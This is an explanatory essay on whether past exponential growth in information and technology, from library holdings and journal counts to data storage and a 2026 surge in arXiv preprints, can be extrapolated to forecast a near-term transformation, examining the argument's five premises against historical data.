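# Can past acceleration in information and technology be extrapolated to a near-term transformation?

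## The argument and its five premises

Extrapolation means extending a pattern in past data to dates for which no data exist yet. Demographers, economists and engineers do it routinely, mostly over short spans. But since the middle of the twentieth century, some writers have used it to argue that a fast-growing quantity tied to information or technology will soon reach an extraordinary level if it keeps growing the same way, and that human life will then change fundamentally. The quantities include the number of scientific journals, which the historian Derek de Solla Price counted, the computing power that the inventor Ray Kurzweil charts, and the world's population. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) recounts that one curve fitted to population reaches infinity in 2026. More recently, forecasters have made the same argument using measures of what AI systems can do.

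A transformation, in what follows, is a change in economy or society comparable to the Industrial Revolution or larger, and it is near-term if it falls within about twenty years of the date of the forecast. Written out in full, the inference has five premises:

1. Some measure of information or technology has grown by a regular law.
2. The measure tracks the thing whose transformation the forecaster predicts.
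3. The law will hold until the predicted date.
4. The data fix that date closely enough to call it near.
5. Reaching the predicted level brings a transformation.

Suppose a forecaster finds that the number of chemistry papers published each year has doubled about every ten years, and concludes that chemistry will remake the economy within twenty years. Premise 1 can be checked by counting the papers. Premise 2 is harder to establish because the forecast concerns chemical knowledge, and chemists could publish twice as many papers without learning twice as much. Premise 3 is about the future, so no count of past papers can settle it. Premise 4 depends on how precisely the records fix the doubling time. If eight years fits about as well as fourteen, a fourfold increase could be sixteen or twenty-eight years away, and only sixteen counts as near. Premise 5 requires the forecaster to explain why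 four times the chemistry would amount to another Industrial Revolution, even if the fourfold increase arrives on time.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). This counts against the argument, but only indirectly against its conclusion. A transformation could still happen for reasons unrelated to any extrapolated trend, so a false premise is no evidence that the coming decades will bring no transformation.

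### Growth rates, doubling times and two senses of acceleration

A quantity that grows by the same percentage in every period grows exponentially. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as an equation in which the speed of growth at any moment equals a constant times the present size. The doubling time is therefore constant. At a yearly growth rate g, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or 14.2 years for 5% growth (g = 0.05). Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

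In everyday speech, growth is accelerating when each year adds more than the last, as happens in all exponential growth. In the strict sense, acceleration means that the percentage growth rate itself rises, so doubling times shorten. The table compares a quantity growing at a steady 5% with one whose growth rate rises by one percentage point every ten years.

| Year | Steady: size | Steady: added in the next year | Rising: yearly growth from this date | Rising: size | Rising: doubling time at that rate |
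|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 5% | 100 | 14.2 years |
| 10 | 163 | 8.1 | 6% | 163 | 11.9 years |
| 20 | 265 | 13.3 | 7% | 292 | 10.2 years |
| 30 | 432 | 21.6 | 8% | 574 | 9.0 years |
| 40 | 704 | 35.2 | 9% | 1,239 | 8.0 years |

After twenty years the two differ by only 10%, a gap that could easily go unnoticed in a rough historical series, but after forty years they differ by 76%.

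Although the steady quantity's yearly additions grow sevenfold over those forty years, the quantity will grow by a factor of 1.63 in the next decade, as it did in every earlier decade. On an ordinary graph, an exponential seems to take off near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge happens to be. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion by giving equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 1,000 takes up as much of the axis as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Acceleration in the strict sense bends the line upward, and a slowdown bends it downward. But the scale also makes discrepancies look smaller. For example, on an axis running from 1 to 10,000, a gap of 10% takes up about a hundredth of the height.

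If the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit, the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential, and its growth is super-exponential. Singular growth, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, requires more than a rising rate. If the growth rate of the rising quantity in the table increased by one percentage point every decade forever, the quantity would still be finite on every date. Ord gives doubly exponential growth as another example of super-exponential growth that is not singular.

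### Versions of the argument since 1904

*A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter by the American historian Henry Adams, already contains nearly the whole inference. Adams measured social progress by coal. He roughly estimated that the power obtained from the world's coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, or grown about 7.2% a year, partly because a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power at the end of the period as at the beginning. As a test, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for each decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower. The test is weak as he presented it, because he named no ship from 1835 for comparison, and seven halvings of 30,000 give 234 whatever the ships of that year were like.

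A constant ten-year doubling is exponential growth, but the growth rate does not rise. Adams got his acceleration by assuming a longer doubling period for the eighteenth century, 25 or 50 years, and then carrying the same rate back to 1400. He acknowledged that these were assumptions and left statisticians to correct them. His evidence for premise 1 therefore covers sixty years, and the acceleration itself is a guess. He then moved from coal to thought, treating the complexity of science as something that doubled along with the fuel (premise 2), and he expected that one more generation of the same movement would require "a new social mind" (premise 5). He also raised the standard objection that if the mind grew as a vegetable does, it would have to reach its limits of growth.

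Five years later, Adams added dates. In an essay dated 1 January 1909, published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. The "mechanical" phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An "electric" phase would therefore last about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the end would come in about 2025. Adams called the effect on the last term negligible. The length of the final phase does barely change, but its date moves by about a hundred years, so premise 4 fails. A worse fault is that the rule's results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the same rule counted in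 months ends the electric phase in 1905.

The argument appears again in an obituary. In one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long memoir of the mathematician, his colleague and friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which gives the "appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The sentence contains no measure, growth law or date, so it amounts to premise 5 without the other four. It is also second-hand. Von Neumann had died in February 1957, it is unclear from the memoir which of the two men chose the wording, and Ulam told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter of 30 December 1957 that the first draft was written in haste. Ulam judged most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War amazingly correct, but said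 his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards proved wrong.

Von Neumann's own published argument is different. His 1955 Fortune essay, *Can we survive technology*, described a crisis in which an accelerating industrial revolution had run out of room on a globe both "undersized and underorganized". He thought industry had reached the absolute limit of a safety factor, the ever wider territory into which it had been able to spread, but that technical progress itself could continue. The danger he described comes from growth on a finite planet and doesn't require a curve that heads for infinity.

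In a 1965 passage that Ord quotes, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every such activity could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Premise 3 then needs different evidence. Instead of pointing to how long a past curve has held, someone who follows Good has to show how much each machine can improve the next and how long each round of improvement takes, and a century of steady doubling times would not establish either.

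### The general case for extrapolating

If a growth rate has held through wars, slumps and the replacement of one technology by another, whatever sustains it probably does not depend on peace, prosperity or any particular technology. Anyone who expects it to stop in the next ten years should therefore give a reason. Such regularities exist. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) describe many technologies whose costs tend to fall exponentially, each at its own rate.

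*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, applies Lindy's law to trends whose causes nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In one exact form of the rule, which reproduces the essay's arithmetic, a trend that has lasted t years has a t / (t + s) chance of lasting another s years. A sixty-year-old trend then has a 75% chance of lasting twenty more years, while a seven-year-old trend has a 26% chance. The rule also assumes that the observer encounters the trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful when writers choose a trend because its recent growth has been spectacular.

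The essay's better evidence is a list of people who predicted too early that a trend would end. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected the yearly growth of solar power to level off, and United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten out. Adams had made the same complaint in *A Law of Acceleration*, where he wrote that scientists fifty years earlier had taken it for granted that the acceleration could not last.

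Simple extrapolation has also done well against expert judgement. The Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, calls it a matter of record that journalists and social commentators using simple extrapolations have often predicted better than very skilled scientists and engineers. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock describe some 28,000 predictions that Tetlock had collected from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than algorithms that automatically predicted more of the same, while formal statistical models did better than both.

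Those questions concerned matters such as inflation, elections and war, and a forecast of more of the same does not obviously favour a coming transformation. It predicts further doublings of computing power, but also that people will live next year much as they do now. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran a test closer to technology in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They made forecasts for six energy technologies as if from various past years and compared them with the costs observed in 2019. The models, which extrapolated costs from either the passage of time or the amount of equipment deployed, came closer to the observed costs than the experts did. Both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

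The experts may struggle partly because people are bad at compounding. Psychologists call the tendency to perceive exponential growth as closer to linear "exponential growth bias". *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* traces the evidence for it back to the 1970s and finds it even among people with advanced training in mathematics. In a March 2020 experiment described in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses lay close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. People can show the bias even when they know about it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the subjects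 who had to estimate case numbers expected other people to underestimate them, yet the subjects still showed the bias themselves. Expressing growth as a doubling time instead of a percentage reduced the error.

These findings weaken one kind of scepticism, the feeling that a projected number is too large to believe. They do not bear on premise 3, because a person can multiply correctly and still be wrong about how long the growth will continue.

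### The general case against

*Intuition and exponential growth* retells the standard illustration of compounding, a legend in which the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The sum over 64 squares is about 18 billion billion grains. People tell the story to show how badly the ruler underestimated the total, but it also illustrates how compounding ends. No ruler could have supplied that much rice, so the doubling would have stopped well before the last square.

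Growth in a finite world always runs into some limit, whether a shortage of material, money or people, or a lack of further use for the product. Ord explains that many growth processes follow an exponential very closely at first because the equation's extra term, for an effect such as overcrowding, is present from the start but too small to notice. As the quantity grows, the extra term grows faster, until it dominates and the curve flattens into an S. A good fit to past data therefore doesn't prove that the extra term is missing, and LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* even calls an exponential indistinguishable from the early stages of an S-curve.

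A trend can also stop after surviving several changes of technology. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to jets, with each taking over as the last approached its limits. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

The finiteness of the world is an incomplete objection to a near-term forecast, though, because it doesn't establish when growth must stop. A critic who insisted at the start of the propeller age that airspeed must eventually level off would have been correct, but nearly all of the rise was still to come. Ord grants that explosive growth would probably stop before its formula reached infinity, but adds that if growth levelled off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, the formula would still be right over a very large range.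 Whether the limit matters therefore depends on where it lies relative to the level in premise 5.

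## How fast information was said to double, and how fast it did

Premise 1, that some measure has grown by a regular law, is the easiest of the five to check. Librarians and historians have been counting books and papers to measure such growth since at least the 1940s. Several famous doubling times for "human knowledge" have circulated over the same decades, but nobody appears to have measured them.

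### Rider's forecast for Yale

In 1944 Fremont Rider, the librarian of Wesleyan University in Connecticut, reported in *The Scholar and the Future of the Research Library* that American research libraries had doubled in size every sixteen years on average. Time magazine repeated his example of Yale, which had 2,748,000 volumes on 80 miles of shelves in 1938. At the same pace, Yale would have 200 million volumes within another century, on 6,000 miles of shelves, with 6,000 cataloguers. The arithmetic is roughly right, since about 6.4 doublings between 1938 and 2040 would take Yale to 228 million volumes.

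Unlike most later doubling claims, Rider's figure has a known source and method. But sixteen years was the average for only one of his groups, ten universities founded before 1849, as Leach explains in *The Growth Rates of Major Academic Libraries* (1976). Libraries at ten men's colleges had doubled every 22 years, and those at ten younger universities every nine and a half. Rider argued that a rate which had held at Harvard and Yale for 200 years would in all probability hold for another hundred. The version of Lindy's law given earlier would put that probability at 67%.

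Keyes Metcalf, who directed Harvard's libraries, thought that the law had already failed. In *The Promise of Microprint* (1945), he pointed out that three of the country's largest collections, at Harvard, Yale and the New York Public Library, had not quadrupled in the previous 32 years, as two doublings would require. Their percentage growth had been falling steadily, and he expected the growth of large libraries to be closer to linear than exponential from then on. Rider replied that the numbers would be astronomical even if libraries doubled only every forty years. But at that rate Yale would have 16 million volumes in 2040, which is not astronomical.

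William Axford made the next check in *Rider Revisited* (1962), using the 25 American university libraries that had passed a million volumes by 1960. He gave their average growth since 1946 as 78%, and Yale's as 24%, and wrote that only four of the 25 had doubled. The volumes in his table show that five had: Michigan, UCLA, Wisconsin, Indiana and Iowa State. His text leaves out Michigan and names Berkeley, which grew by about 81%. Iowa State grew by 172%, but the table misprints this as 58%. Axford took 78% as a clear shortfall against Rider's law. With Iowa State corrected, the average is about 83% in fourteen years, equivalent to doubling every 16 years, as Rider had claimed. But this average gives UCLA, which started with half a million volumes, the same weight as Harvard, which had nearly five million. Adding up all the volumes in the table gives growth of 66%, or a doubling time of about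 19 years. Axford's selection also favours Rider, because a list of the libraries that were large in 1960 will tend to include the ones that had grown fastest.

Leach's study has the same bias, since he took the 25 largest university libraries of 1973–74 and followed them back to 1962–63. Growth rates varied widely, and larger libraries tended to grow more slowly, though the average of 4.77% a year, which means doubling in about 15 years, appears to support Rider. Texas, with 1.6 million volumes at the start, was on course to double in 10 years, Yale in 26 and Harvard in 32. The five largest libraries all grew by less than 4% a year. Leach estimated that growth tends to slow at around three million volumes, although enough funding could prevent this, as at Toronto, where the Ontario government decided in the 1960s to improve graduate education and the library grew quickly until 1970.

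Leach also compared Rider's projections with the actual collections of eleven libraries from the original study. Yale was projected to have 11.0 million volumes by 1970 but had 5.6 million. Harvard was 47% below its projection, and only Illinois and North Carolina had kept up with theirs. Yale now reports about 15 million volumes, including electronic ones, but under Rider's law it would have roughly 124 million.

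So the sixteen-year law described libraries that were mostly young and small, but Rider applied it to one that was no longer either. A 1965 Purdue University study of 58 research libraries, which Leach reviews, made a similar error. It found a composite doubling time of 17 years and concluded that there was little chance of a slowdown before 1980. A later edition, with data up to 1969–70, acknowledged that growth was already faltering. Rider was right about the shortage of space, though. Leach read the annual reports of ten of the libraries and found that all ten were short of it.

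### Price's counts and the scientists alive now

In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), Derek de Solla Price counted the scientific journals founded since 1665. He found that the total had grown tenfold every half-century, from about ten in 1750 to about 10,000 in 1900, which is a doubling every 15 years. Because he counted foundings, the total included journals that had since closed. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, add that he also used the papers in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* and the references listed in a citation index for 1961. They summarise his result as a doubling of science every 10 to 15 years.

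Price's evidence can therefore be traced, but his numbers are more approximate than they look. The sociologist Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, the founder of the citation index, wrote the foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, a later edition of Price's 1963 book. They give his estimate of the total growth of science as five orders of magnitude in three centuries, which is a doubling every 18 years. Doubling every 15 years would give six orders of magnitude over the same period, ten times as much.

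The foreword also repeats Price's most quoted remark, that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. It sounds like a description of an extraordinary moment in history, but it follows from any steady exponential with a suitable doubling time. Suppose that the number of people who become scientists each year doubles every 15 years, and that each of them works for 45 years. The total number of people who have ever become scientists then also doubles every 15 years, so 45 years ago it stood at one-eighth of its present size. That eighth has retired or died. The other seven-eighths, or 87.5%, have joined since and are still working. With a career of L years and a doubling time of T years, the share is

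1 − 2^(−L/T) = 1 − 2^(−45/15) = 87.5%.

The formula does not depend on the date, so Price's remark would have been as true in 1800 as it was in 1963, provided the same growth had already been going on for a good while. Near the very beginning of that growth, the share is even higher, because few scientists have had time to retire. Under constant exponential growth, no date is special, and people at any point will find that most of what they are counting is recent.

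The share depends on the growth rate, and a doubling time of 24 years lowers it to 73%. If recruitment had stayed level after 1963, the share would have fallen to about 68% by 2008. So Price's remark is decent evidence that the number of scientists had been growing fast for a long time, but not of acceleration in the strict sense. Price himself expected the growth to level off.

### The doubling of "human knowledge"

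The American newsman Bill Downs (1965), in *The Future of Humanity*, said that the total body of human knowledge had doubled between the year 1 and 1750, again by 1900, again by 1950, and again by 1960. By these figures, the growth rate itself rose, from 0.04% a year in the first interval to 0.5%, 1.4% and 7.2% in the next three.

Downs credited the estimates to the "National Education Administration", or NEA, by which he probably meant the National Education Association, the American teachers' organisation. He named no report, author or method. No NEA publication with these figures has been found, so their origin is unknown. It is also hard to think of anything that someone in the 1960s could have counted for both the year 1 and the year 1750. Downs himself was casual about what had doubled, and in his next paragraph he described the doubled body of knowledge as "twice the brain power" of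 the Roman legions.

Later writers have attributed the schedule to a more respectable source. The American author Robert Anton Wilson, who did much to spread it, credited Georges Anderla, an economist who wrote a study of future information needs for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1973. Anderla's study cannot be the source of the doublings of 1750, 1900, 1950 and 1960, because Downs had broadcast them eight years earlier. Wilson's version also has an extra doubling in 1500, so the two versions differ by a factor of two on how much knowledge grew between the year 1 and 1750. Neither includes data that could show which is right.

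A third version is attributed to the American inventor Buckminster Fuller. His *Critical Path* (1981) is usually said to contain a "knowledge doubling curve", on which knowledge doubled about once a century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. People who repeat this claim do not say what unit Fuller used to measure knowledge or which records he relied on. The figures attributed to him also conflict with those of Downs, who said that the doubling that ended in 1900 took 150 years and the next took fifty.

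In *Knowledge Doubling Time & Singularity?*, a post to a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, Anders Sandberg (2002) asked where the numbers in one such list of doublings came from. He compared them to other dramatic statistics that people repeat to support a popular position and never check. He also noted that counting journals, papers or doctoral theses would measure the growth of knowledge only if the average knowledge in each stayed constant.

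The fastest figure of this kind is a forecast, usually attributed to IBM, that knowledge would double every twelve hours. Its likeliest source is IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a marketing paper about data storage, which projected that by 2010 the world's "information base" would be doubling every 11 hours. The passage is about the global stock of digital data rather than knowledge, and the paper gives no source for the projection.

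The 11-hour figure cannot be right even for data. An amount of data that doubles every 11 hours grows about 40,000-fold in a week. Elsewhere in the same paper, IBM estimated that business email was growing by 25–30% a year, or doubling roughly every three years. After 2010, the storage company EMC (2011) announced that the world's information was more than doubling every two years, according to a study it had sponsored from the research firm IDC. A report by the consultancy Stratecast (2011), which IBM hosted on its own website, includes a chart credited to IBM with information doubling every 18 to 24 months, which is 1,200 to 1,600 times as long as 11 hours.

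### What better counts show

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) is the most thorough measurement of growth in scientific publications. It combines four databases (Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions) and fits growth curves to the cumulative number of publications up to 2018. With a single exponential curve fitted to the whole period, the number grows by 4.10% a year and doubles every 17.3 years, which is fairly close to Price's figure.

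A single rate fits much worse than a series of different ones, though. They describe four phases:

| Phase | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

(Their abstract mentions five segments. The fifth would cover the Second World War, and for all publications taken together it improves the fit by a negligible amount.)

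Growth sped up, slowed down and sped up again, and it was fastest in the nineteenth century. Extrapolating the acceleration of the early 1800s into the twentieth century would have given wrong predictions for seventy years. The schedule that Downs broadcast cannot have been based on counts of publications. It has knowledge doubling once between 1750 and 1900 and again between 1900 and 1950, but at the rates in the table, the number of publications grew about 500-fold in the first period and about sixfold in the second.

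The growth estimates for the early phases are less reliable than those for the later ones. Only Dimensions goes back to the seventeenth century. Microsoft Academic starts in 1800, Scopus in 1861 and Web of Science in 1900, and Bornmann and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They also found that the technical sciences grew by 22.78% a year between 1793 and 1810, and left the reasons to future studies. Europe was at war for most of those 17 years, so the high rate may reflect how publications were recorded more than how fast science grew.

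Cumulative totals have their own drawback, because a slowdown in publishing takes a long time to show up clearly in them. Suppose a field has produced 100 papers and is growing by 5% a year, and its output then stays at five new papers every year. Fourteen years later the cumulative total is still growing by about 3% a year, although yearly output has not risen at all.

Counts of yearly output avoid that problem and give a lower rate. In their earlier paper, Bornmann and Mutz counted the 38.5 million publications that Web of Science listed for 1980 to 2012 and found growth of 2.96% a year, a doubling time of 23.7 years. That rate could understate the growth of science, because Web of Science covers only part of what scientists publish and could miss growth elsewhere. It could also be too high, because the database adds journals that already existed. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study by Michels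 and Schmoch in which the number of articles in the database rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008, while the part of the rise that came from the growth of science itself was 17%.

The same paper is the source of a far shorter doubling time, 8.9 years, that often appears in discussions of the growth of science. Since no database covers all early publications, Bornmann and Mutz also sorted the 756 million references in papers published between 1980 and 2012 by the year of the work cited. The number of cited works per year grew by 0.45% a year until about 1753, by 2.35% until 1926 and by 8.13% until 2000. The last rate gives the 8.9-year doubling time. For the medical and health sciences alone, the doubling time was 7.8 years.

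The growth rate at least triples from each phase to the next, but this is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, because the method doesn't separate growth in publishing from the ageing of older work. There are fewer references to 1950 than to 1990 partly because scientists published less in 1950, and partly because they have lost interest in much of what came out then. If publications double every 20 years and the chance of a work still being cited halves with every 16 years of age (a figure assumed for illustration), the number of references doubles every 8.9 years (1/20 + 1/16 = 1/8.9), even though publishing never grows faster than 3.5% a year. Bornmann and Mutz themselves concluded that ageing had probably inflated the rate.

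Ageing at a constant rate would add the same amount to growth in every period, so it cannot by itself produce acceleration. It can do so if interest falls steeply for the work of recent decades but hardly at all for the few old classics still cited, because the inflation is then concentrated near the present. The direct counts suggest that something like this happened, since they give faster growth than the references do for the eighteenth century and slower growth for the twentieth.

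Measurements in bytes give much shorter doubling times than any count of papers. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López tracked some sixty technologies and found that the world's storage capacity had grown by 23% a year between 1986 and 2007, doubling about every three years and four months. They estimated how much the world's devices could hold, while IDC, in the study for EMC, estimated how much data people created and copied in a year. According to InternetNews' *Enterprises Face Data Growth Explosion*, IDC estimated the yearly output of about thirty classes of devices and applications and converted it into megabytes using assumptions about usage and compression. Much of that data was never stored, and a file sent to ten people counted many times over.

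The next table compares these series. Its last column shows each one extended by twenty years, the longest span that counts as near-term.

| Series | What it counts | Doubling time | Growth in twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornmann and Mutz, 1980–2012 | Papers per year in one database | 23.7 years | 1.8-fold |
| Bornmann and colleagues, whole period | All papers to date in four databases | 17.3 years | 2.2-fold |
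| Bornmann and colleagues, since 1952 | All papers to date in four databases | 14.0 years | 2.7-fold |
| Bornmann and Mutz, 1926–2000 | Cited works by year of publication | 8.9 years | 4.8-fold |
| Hilbert and López, 1986–2007 | Capacity to store bytes | 3.3 years | 63-fold |
| EMC, 2011 | Bytes created and copied per year | Under 2 years | Over 1,000-fold |

Most of the gap between the papers and the bytes comes from the unit of measurement. EMC illustrated its 2011 total of 1.8 zettabytes (1.8 thousand billion billion bytes) as 200 billion two-hour high-definition films, or 9 billion bytes per film. The plain text of a long book takes up about a million bytes, so one such film adds as much to the total as about 9,000 books. When people switch from sending each other text to sending video, the number of bytes multiplies even if nobody writes more.

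Several of these measures have grown roughly exponentially for decades, and Premise 1 holds for them in that limited sense. But none of the direct counts of publications has doubled at the ever-shorter intervals given in the popular schedules. A twenty-year projection of "information" can range from less than a doubling to a thousandfold increase, depending on which series the forecaster picks.

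## Whether more published information means more progress

Premise 2 requires the measure to track whatever the forecaster expects to be transformed. Claims about "information" doubling usually conflate four things: stored data, published text, knowledge, and technical or economic effect. A telescope that photographs the sky every night adds to stored data even if nobody looks at the images, and most images never lead to a paper. An astronomer who writes a paper about some of them adds published text. The paper adds knowledge if it establishes something astronomers did not know. It has a technical or economic effect if someone uses the result, for example to build a better instrument, but most papers never lead to one.

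Paper counts can help forecast the growth of knowledge even if the two grow at different rates. If knowledge grows as the square root of the number of papers, then papers that double every 14 years give knowledge that doubles every 28 years, and a forecaster who knew this could correct for it. But if each doubling of the papers adds the same amount of knowledge, exponential growth in papers produces only linear growth in knowledge. Researchers have no agreed unit of knowledge that would settle which relation holds, so they have had to test the link indirectly.

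### A paper explosion

In 1961, Rudolph Peierls joked to his colleague N. David Mermin that the journal *Physical Review* would soon be filling shelves faster than the speed of light, but that this would not violate relativity, which only forbids signals from travelling that fast, because the journal conveyed no information. *What's wrong with this library?* (Mermin, 1990) reports that the journal had since doubled almost three times, about once per decade. If it filled a metre of shelf a year in 1961 (an assumption), it would need about 53 doublings to reach the speed of light, which would take some 500 years at that pace.

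Mermin also counted 32 journals in Cornell's physical sciences library that he would have been embarrassed to admit he never looked at. A physicist's reading time does not double every decade, so people like him never read much of the additional text.

Librarians had begun to measure duplicate publication, one part of the gap between the growth of publications and the growth of knowledge. In January 1971 Voos, in *The Information Explosion; or, Redundancy Reduces the Charge!*, examined a 1% random sample of American articles listed in *Chemical Abstracts*. He asked the US Defense Documentation Center to search for technical reports by the same authors, and found that 11% of the articles from 1955 and 27% of those from 1960 were also available as reports. Voos called the result an explosion of paper, not of information. He quoted Gertrude London, who had asked in 1968 whether an increase in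 publications automatically brings a corresponding growth in knowledge.

A constant share of duplicates would make the total too high without changing its doubling time, but Voos found that the share rose. A count of articles and reports together would have included 111 documents for every 100 articles in 1955 and 127 in 1960, which adds nearly three percentage points a year to the apparent growth. Voos acknowledged that his samples were limited, and this error would not affect counts of journal papers alone, such as Price's.

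### Research effort and its results

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares research effort directly with the technical improvement it produced, without counting papers. To measure effort, it divides research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. It defines research productivity as the percentage rate of improvement divided by that number.

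The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doubling continued from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took about 18 times as many researchers to sustain it, which means research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. Research effort on chips doubled roughly every ten years while the chips kept improving at the same percentage rate, so a forecaster who expected progress to speed up along with the effort would have been wrong for four decades. The paper also found declines in research productivity for crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

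The main objection is that Bloom and his co-authors count ideas in percentage improvements, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand is as large an achievement as going from one billion to two billion. Measured in transistors instead, the yearly gain grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years, and the gain per researcher about 165,000-fold. They used percentages because they were testing theories of growth in which a fixed number of researchers produces a constant percentage improvement. But "ideas are getting harder to find" is true only when ideas are counted that way. Research effort is still not a good measure of progress, because effort and results grew at very different rates in either unit.

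In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used the citations of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents to look for changes in knowledge itself. Each paper's score is an average over the later papers that cite it or any of its references. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the scored paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both the paper and one of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. For example, a paper with ten later papers counted as +1, five as −1 and five as 0 scores 0.25. A high score suggests that the paper made its predecessors unnecessary.

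"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" (2023) reports that the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in each broad field it covers. The number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed roughly constant even as the total number of papers multiplied, which suggests that the growth in publishing did not come with more highly original work.

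Critics have blamed the citation data for the reported decline. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) points out that a paper with no references listed in the database automatically gets the highest possible score, because every later paper that cites it counts as +1. Such entries are more common among older papers, and the critics attributed the decline to their falling share. Park and his co-authors replied that the decline remains when they allow for these entries. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) raises a separate problem. Reference lists have become longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite something on the list, and scores fall even if science has not changed.

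The dispute leaves the size of the decline in doubt, and perhaps its existence. But the critics have not shown that original work grew as fast as the number of papers, which premise 2 requires.

### The surge in preprints in 2026

The number of papers posted to arXiv rose unusually fast in 2026, and the rise is a good test of what can be learned from such counts. ArXiv is a server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post preprints, papers that usually have not yet been peer reviewed. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) analyses monthly submissions using only the counts and the data attached to each paper, such as its authors and subject, because programs that try to detect machine-written text are unreliable.

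His basic model is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, adjusted for the calendar month and its number of weekdays. He fitted it to data from 2010 onwards and let the slope change in April 2020 and April 2021 to account for the pandemic. He then tested every later month as the date of a further change in the growth rate, accepting one only if the improved fit outweighed a statistical penalty for added complexity. This meant he did not have to choose a date in advance based on when a famous product came out.

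Submissions had grown by about 9% a year for three decades, doubling roughly every eight years. That is faster than the scientific literature as a whole, probably in part because more researchers began posting their papers there. Contaldi found two changes in the growth rate since the pandemic. The earlier change, in mid-2022, preceded ChatGPT's release and is hard to separate from the post-pandemic recovery. This change came from the expansion of AI research within computer science. Papers with no computer science listing kept growing at about 8% a year until November 2025.

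The later break falls between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released "agentic" models, which can carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science averaged 17% above their earlier trend. In September 2026, arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions across all fields. Mathematics papers not also listed under computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

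The next table shows how much submissions from January to September grew over the same months of the previous year, excluding papers listed under computer science.

| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | 15.1% | 38.3% |
| Theoretical high-energy physics | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Astrophysics | 12.1% | 14.3% |
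| Experimental high-energy physics | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| Quantitative biology | 19.7% | −3.4% |

Fields whose research consists mostly of reasoning and writing grew the most, as one would expect if agentic models caused the surge. The comparison within high-energy physics is especially useful because theorists and experimenters share conferences, funding and publishing habits, yet only the theorists' output sped up. Contaldi also found that the ranking of fields by growth does not match a survey of who uses a popular agentic coding tool, in which mathematicians came last. He suggests that the models' ability at a field's central task matters more than how many people use a particular product. But the argument that the models caused the surge rests on its timing and this pattern across fields, and he grants that an unrelated change affecting the formal fields in early 2026 would look the same.

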